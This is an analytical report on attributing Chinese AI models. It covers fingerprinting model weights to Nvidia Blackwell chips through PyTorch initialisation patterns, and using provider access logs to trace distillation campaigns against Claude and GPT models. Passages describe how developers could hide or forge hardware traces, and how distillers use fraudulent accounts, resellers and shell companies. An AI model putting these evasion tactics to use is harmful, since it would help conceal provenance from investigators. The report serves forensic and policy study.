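The claims about Moonshot concern Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the company released in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment at the time. About a week later The Information gave a different location. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, The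 Information's sources described Moonshot combining capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single one had enough Blackwells, and reworking the network between the data centres. Both accounts could be true, since Moonshot may have used several sites, but only The Information's was about a run inside China.

Two more reports followed in November. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens* summarises Bloomberg's report on filings with regulators in Beijing. The filings recorded a contract that Moonshot had signed in August to rent 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip. They valued the servers at $64.8 million and placed them in China. Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy, and they no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked it for comment. The filings are the only documents in this series of allegations, but they can't explain how K3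 was trained, because Moonshot signed the contract after K3 had come out and 32 servers, at the usual eight chips each, hold only 256 chips.

Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) describes the other report, from CNBC, whose sources claimed that Moonshot had looked for Blackwells to rent in Europe. One mentioned groups of 8,000 or more. Two thought that Moonshot mainly wanted them for serving users, and a third knew of interest in training. None reported a finished deal. One described a proposal that Moonshot pay 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because the cloud companies feared that the US government would ban such rentals.

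Their fear was reasonable, because proof that K3 had come from Blackwells would not have proved a violation. When Moonshot trained K3, American law generally stopped Chinese companies from buying Blackwells but not from renting them abroad, as Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* explains. The November rule on remote access came later.

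### How starting values reveal a chip

Until November 2026 nobody had published technical evidence for any of this. On 12 November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of model weights. It found patterns that match Blackwell chips in the weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

The method depends on initialisation, the step before training in which software fills a model with small, random-looking starting values. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, generates these values on Nvidia chips with a formula called Philox. The programmer gives the formula a number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of values.

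A chip fills billions of positions by dividing the work among many parallel threads. In a simplified example from DePue, cited by Kasanmascheff, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the first thread produces the same numbers but puts them in positions 1, 41 and 81. The order of the numbers in the finished model therefore depends on the number of threads.

PyTorch sets the number of workers based on the chip. Nvidia chips contain blocks of processing units called streaming multiprocessors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 of these blocks, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each block runs 2,048 threads when there are many weights to fill, so a Hopper chip has about 270,000 workers, a B200 has 303,000 and a GB200 has 311,000. The number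 of workers is also the distance between a worker's first value and its second.

Training then overwrites nearly all the starting values, but some survive. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and if a token never appears in the training data, its row barely changes. Many other weights change a lot but stay weakly correlated with their starting values, which is enough to detect a match if there are many weights. If n weights have a correlation of r with their starting values, the match exceeds chance by about r × √n standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.05 and a million weights, that is 50 standard deviations.

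DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout to find ones that reproduced the surviving values, then checked the best matches on weights he had kept out of the search. With that many attempts, some wrong combinations will match well by luck. Unemployment Labs puts the best lucky match at about 8 sigma (standard deviations), which is slightly cautious, since odds of one in six trillion correspond to a little over 7. The best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and no reported test fell below 20.

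Those numbers rule out only chance. A different chip or different software that produced the same layout would also match at 1,385 sigma.

### Tests on real chips and known models

DePue therefore ran ordinary PyTorch on physical chips with the seeds he had recovered. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values of DeepSeek-V3, and a B300 did not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For V4-Flash, the H100 did not match, but the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. Changing the seed by one broke the matches. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested.

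V3 and V4-Flash had the same seed, which is consistent with both coming from one company's code. For an unclaimed model, though, a shared seed would be weak evidence of a common maker, because programmers tend to reuse a few favourite seeds.

As a second test, DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. One of the models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and the weights show the 152-block layout. Twenty-four successes out of 24 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. Developers who disclose their hardware also have no reason to disguise it, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when a developer does disguise it.

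The table shows when each company's models changed.

| Company | Latest model matching Hopper before the change | First models matching Blackwell | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 | 148 and 152 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 152 |

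The sixth model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro of November, starts from the same seed as K3 and is probably K3 with more post-training, which would mean the six models came from five large runs. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in its weights. These varied results make the method more convincing than if it had found Blackwell in every model.

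The 152 blocks in K3 fit the GB300s that Kratsios named, but not the B300s in the Beijing filings, which have 148. DeepSeek's two V4 models have different layouts, so the company apparently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell machine. If the American official was right that DeepSeek planned to remove the indicators of American chips, it overlooked these layouts.

### What the trace leaves open

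The trace comes from the chip that created the starting values, which is a tiny part of the work, and a developer can do the rest of the training on another machine. Unemployment Labs therefore claims that the pattern "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwells did the training. This seems the natural reading for the largest models, since a developer with thousands of Blackwells would hardly use them only to initialise a model. The inference would be much weaker if the developer had just a few.

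The trace also doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. The weights would be the same whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia, Thailand or a rented hall in Europe. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* mentions that Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia could export Blackwells when these models were being trained.

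The surviving values also cannot settle the older dispute over whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it disclosed, or on H100s, as critics suspected. The H800, the H200 and the H100 in its usual server form all have 132 blocks and leave the same pattern.

AMD's MI300X is the only alternative to Blackwell that DePue identified. It normally runs 304 compute units but can be configured to use 148 or 152, and when he did this on a real MI300X, it reproduced the Blackwell layouts. For V4-Flash, he could tell the two companies' chips apart because they round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values for which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not do this for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because the developer would have had to configure every initialising chip in the same unusual way. The use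 of AMD chips would also matter less politically than it seems, because the United States restricts exports of the MI300X to China too.

The chip counts are much rougher than the identification of the chips. Unemployment Labs divided each model's estimated FLOP by the FLOP one Blackwell would perform at 35% of its maximum speed over a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). Early press reports gave higher figures than the revised report does.

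| Model | Early press figure for chips | Range in the revised report | Best estimate in the revised report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | | 250–4,500 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,000 | 750–6,000 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 4,500 | 1,000–8,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | | 200–2,000 | 500–600 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | | 400–6,500 | 1,100–1,650 |
| All five | 12,000 | | 6,600–9,250 |

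The revised total is the sum of the best estimates. At $70,000 per chip, the largest clusters would cost $150–200 million in the revised report, compared with $200–300 million in the early accounts. Even in the revised report, the high end of a range is up to 18 times the low end, and according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers say they are not confident in the figures. The counts also assume that Blackwells did all the training, so using them as evidence that these companies used Blackwells would be circular.

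SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China in recent years, which Financial Express converts to as many as 1.5 million chips. The five runs would need about half a percent of that number. Reuters went through more than 150 Chinese procurement, investment and company records and found projects worth $3.2 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. That is enough money for up to 46,000 Blackwells. Records like these show that the chips were probably available in China, but they don't connect any chip to a model. The starting values connect a model to a type of chip but give no location.

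Few people outside Unemployment Labs have checked the result. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed it independently, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, as of 14 November the public code included data for only five sets of weights, with none for V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers his scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies.

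The weights are public, and a B300 or GB200 can be rented by the hour, so any competent group could repeat the test on V4-Flash or K3 within days. If a few do so and get the same rows, the identification will no longer depend on who first published it. The idea that starting values last also has some support from *SeedPrints*, a paper on identifying a model's ancestry. *SeedPrints* finds that the random start gives even an untrained model reproducible biases in its predictions, and treats these biases as a lasting mark of the seed.

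### What the method could do for small runs

Unlike heat, electricity use and rent, the trace in the starting values doesn't shrink when the training run is smaller. A run on 37 chips leaves the same pattern as a run on 3,700, because the pattern depends on the type of chip, not the number of chips. Examining it also requires no cooperation from utilities, cloud providers or foreign governments.

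Matching weights to hardware only works on a model trained from scratch. If a copier downloaded Kimi K3 and trained it a little further on eight H100s, the weights would still match a GB200 or GB300, with K3's seed. The match would show that the model descends from K3, but an investigator who took it as evidence of the copier's hardware would wrongly look for someone with Blackwells. The same thing happened with Kimi K3.1-Pro, except that the company that made the base model also did the extra training.

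The copier's own chips would leave a trace only in any parts that the copier added. Someone who gave a copied model new tokens or extra layers would have to create starting values for them, probably on the machine at hand. For example, most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Investigators should therefore look at each part of a model separately, since finding one layout for the whole model may hide a second.

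If the small maker did train from scratch, a 132-block pattern would point to Hopper, which almost any AI company, university or cloud customer could have used. Even a maker that owns Blackwells may have kept its old Hoppers, so the pattern would exclude hardly anyone. A Blackwell pattern narrows the candidates more, but how much depends on the country and the date. It would have helped identify the maker of a Chinese model in 2025. By late 2026, four Chinese developers had apparently used Blackwells, and in the United States the chip is common. The pattern also gives an earliest possible date for the model, because nobody can initialise a model on a chip that is not yet on sale.

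The method is better at catching a false account. If a company claimed to have trained a model entirely on Huawei chips, it would have to explain any surviving Nvidia pattern. It could say it only initialised the model on an Nvidia chip, but it would then be admitting that it had owned or rented one. This could matter more over time, since Ríos and colleagues find that Chinese developers increasingly mix domestic chips with Nvidia's.

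A maker can avoid leaving these traces with little effort. PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, and the number of possible seeds is about three million times the number of combinations DePue searched, so a maker who picked one at random would probably escape a search of that size. It could also create the starting values on a CPU or overwrite the rows for unused tokens, which would at least remove the exact matches. DePue recovered no pattern from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have started hiding its traces, or it may just have changed its software, and the weights don't show which.

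A developer could also forge this evidence. DePue's search depends on being able to calculate what any layout would look like, and a forger could use the same calculation to lay out a model's starting values as if they came from a different chip. A small group with a few H100s could make its model appear to have been initialized on a GB300. It would gain little today because few investigators check, but the incentive would be stronger if courts or export officials came to rely on the method.

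Finally, the method requires the model's weights. Nobody could have used it on Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha while programmers could only send that model questions. Investigators could use it on weights from a seized server or an anonymous upload to a download site. If a model is available only as a service, the evidence has to come from the company running it or from whoever can see its customers.

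## Provider access logs as evidence of distillation

A developer that distils a closed model may need too few chips of its own to stand out in chip sales records or power bills. But the closed model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can log every request. The distillation campaigns that American companies have reported involved millions of requests.

### From a request to a company name

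Large customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions automatically. The provider can log the text of each question and answer, along with metadata (details other than the text) such as the account, its payment method, the time, and the internet address the request came from.

A single request is rarely enough to identify distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example, similar to prompts the company has seen, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic treats it as distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,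 CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs suggested by American agencies, including accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

The provider then has to work out who is behind the accounts. Accounts that share a payment method or send requests in sync probably have one operator, and Anthropic grouped DeepSeek's accounts partly on this basis. To identify the operator, the provider needs evidence linking the accounts to a known person or organization. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from another group of accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

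Anthropic's later figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), show why the grouping matters. The last column is a simple division.

| Operator | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
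| Moonshot, one episode | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

One office worker might send thirteen requests a day, so the volume from a single Xiaomi account would not have looked odd.

Correctly identifying the company doesn't prove that it trained on the answers. It could have wanted them for testing or ordinary programming, and Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to build internal software. Sometimes the prompts make the purpose clear. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Logs of that work might include the number of chips used, though Anthropic hasn't published any such figure.

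### Anthropic's disclosures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", citing IP addresses, metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

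The MiniMax case provides stronger evidence linking requests to a particular model than the other cases do. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing was consistent with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September report covers seven companies, again with high confidence.

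| Company | Requests reported in February | Requests reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
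| SenseTime | | no figure |

These counts are poor measures of how much training data each company got. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot had begun passing some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but the counts may include some it didn't keep.

The counts also depend on how much traffic the provider has attributed. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to American senators in which Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges to Alibaba between April and June, through 25,000 accounts. Three months later, the reported total for May to July was 151 million. At the reported peak rate, the extra 122 million would take about 41 days. So either Alibaba stayed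 close to its peak for weeks after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was the model behind Hunter Alpha. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered it for free partly to collect programmers' sessions, which it then replayed through Claude to make training data. Most of those requests came as the free period was ending, and the data were for future models, so Anthropic's logs probably would not have identified Hunter Alpha's maker before Xiaomi did.

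Anthropic publishes little about distillation that an outsider could check. The same September report lists web domains and a network address for a group that ran fake dating apps, so that other companies can look for them, but it has no such list for distillation.

### The agencies' advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

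| Company | Period | Some of the alleged teachers | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
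| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | |

The DeepSeek entry can't be right as written. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. At least eight of the twelve teacher models listed came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, which is too late even for the end date of mid-2025.

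If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, all twelve teachers could fit the timeline, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 in December, but the stated end date would be wrong. Under either reading, only a few models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have been teachers for the original V3 and R1.

Two other entries are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, although its weights are open and Moonshot needed nobody's permission to run it. They also claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which runs Fable, mentions only one attempt to distill it, by Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Moonshot might have bought Fable conversations from a reseller, or the agencies might have seen traffic that Anthropic had not attributed, but neither document explains the discrepancy.

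The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. They don't estimate that cost, but at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, even 20 billion tokens would add only $500,000, less than a tenth of the published figure. The data could still be worth far more than DeepSeek paid for it, as the student models trained on a thousand good examples suggest. If stronger models supplied some of V3's abilities, the $5.6 million is a poor measure of what it took to create them. For V3, those stronger models can't include any released in 2025.

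The agencies have not published how they linked the requests to the companies. Their section on attribution gives dates, teacher models and the skills copied, but no request count for any of the six companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the rest of the document as indicators, tactics and countermeasures. These help a provider find copiers in its own logs but don't let a reader test the accusations.

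The agencies may also have relied on Anthropic for part of their evidence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory includes two details Anthropic had already published in February: MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for written reasoning. If the agencies did rely on Anthropic, the advisory and Anthropic's reports don't independently confirm each other. But the agencies name StepFun, which Anthropic doesn't, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic names.

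OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 30 September, OpenAI announced it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). It attributed only a core cluster of these users to people linked to Moonshot.

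In late October The Information, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs (summarised in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). Nobody has published logs or account records that would support the claim.

### Denials and the charge of kicking away the ladder

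Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published an article about the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He said that distillation was common throughout the industry and called the accusations a way of kicking away the ladder, meaning that American companies want to stop others from using the methods that helped them rise. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as well.

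Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also see a political campaign, which they attribute to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models. They trace it to a White House memo of 23 April 2026, in which Michael Kratsios accused entities in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios noted at the time that President Trump was about to visit Beijing, where it expected him to seek economic concessions.

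Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method. Anthropic objects to companies taking a rival's outputs without permission, using false identities and stolen payment cards. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing products, but no court has ruled on the campaigns. The accusers' own practices are also in dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its use of copyrighted work.

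None of this matters much for attribution. An investigator needs to know whether a model's maker trained it on Claude's answers, and the reply that everyone distils does not answer that question. Moonshot denies doing so, but its denial is as hard to check as the accusation.

### Copying that the logs miss

The greatest difficulty is resold access, because even when a provider has correctly grouped a set of accounts, the group may not belong to one company. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese users buy it from intermediaries that operate many accounts and pass requests along. According to Lawfare, their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70–90% less than the official price. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba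 used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The content of a prompt can also point to the wrong user. Some of the requests that DeepSeek passed to Claude came from a technician working with data from a Russian defence ministry agency. Someone who read only the prompts might have concluded that the agency was using Claude, when the technician presumably thought he was using DeepSeek.

A company can also obtain a teacher model's answers without sending it any requests. SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. The provider's logs of those conversations contain many real people's own questions, but not the buyer's identity. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access only to American models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect customers' conversations. Investigators could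 trace the shell company through the logs, but they would need company records or an informant to link it to MiniMax.

If a copier runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips, no provider has a log of the requests. This takes little compute. By the earlier estimate, R1 could write the 800,000 examples for DeepSeek's own students in about five days on one H100. The hacking tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 suggest that open models are now strong enough for this to matter. CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from the copy. The American provider would have a record of only the first developer's requests, even though every later student would owe some of its ability to the American model.

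Smaller copying projects are harder to detect in logs, as they are in chip counts, because they leave a smaller trace. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 59,029 requests for s1, less than half an hour of Alibaba's peak traffic. Spread over 1,500 accounts for 20 days, that would be about two requests per account per day. A maker that wants one dangerous skill rather than a competitive general model might need no more. Searching the logs for suspicious subjects may not help either, since Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about them.

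Finally, a provider can search only the records it has kept. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their prompts, and Anthropic reports that some state-linked users have abused these arrangements.

These gaps make it hard to tell whether defences work. In October Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90–99%. That figure covers only harvesting that Anthropic detected. Part of the drop could come from copiers who hid better or bought transcripts elsewhere. The Information's sources said the new safeguards had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI.

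### Access logs beside compute records

Where logs exist, they can be far more specific than compute records. A log may lead to a particular researcher on a particular day, whereas a list of companies with 40 H100s may have thousands of names. An investigator with an unclaimed model could look for signs of its teacher, then ask that teacher's provider which groups of accounts collected large amounts of suitable data before the model appeared. The investigator could then compare the names on those accounts with the companies that had enough chips. Several companies might remain, because many laboratories copy the same popular teachers. A company's absence from the logs would not clear it, since it could have bought the data or used an open-weight teacher.

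Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, because copying at scale still requires advanced chips. This is partly true. Suppose Alibaba had used all 151 million exchanges to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, and each exchange had contained 5,000 tokens, like the examples from R1. One pass through the data would take

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.51 × 10^8 × 5,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

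or about 30 H100s for 90 days. Pre-training the model, reinforcement learning and experiments would take many more chips, so export controls can still slow a company that builds its own base model. They would hardly affect one that downloads a base model and adds what it has copied.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the accuser holds it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for export controls. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that the February disclosure might have been partly meant to build a case against selling Chinese companies more chips, according to TechInformed. These interests don't make the accusations false, and three sets of accusers have named Moonshot and DeepSeek. But only Anthropic's staff and the people they choose can examine Anthropic's logs, whereas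 outsiders can repeat the Blackwell tests on published weights.

Providers have a fair reason not to publish their access logs. The requests contain customers' names, code and business plans, and details of how a provider identified one copier would help others avoid detection. An outside auditor could examine a sample in confidence and report how many attributions the evidence supported. Neither the companies nor the agencies have announced such a check on these cases.

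Providers also choose which cases to make public. All seven companies in Anthropic's September report are Chinese, and Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, which makes any use by them suspicious. An American company could use an ordinary account in its own name to collect Claude's answers and train a rival model on them. Anthropic's reports do not show how often that happens.
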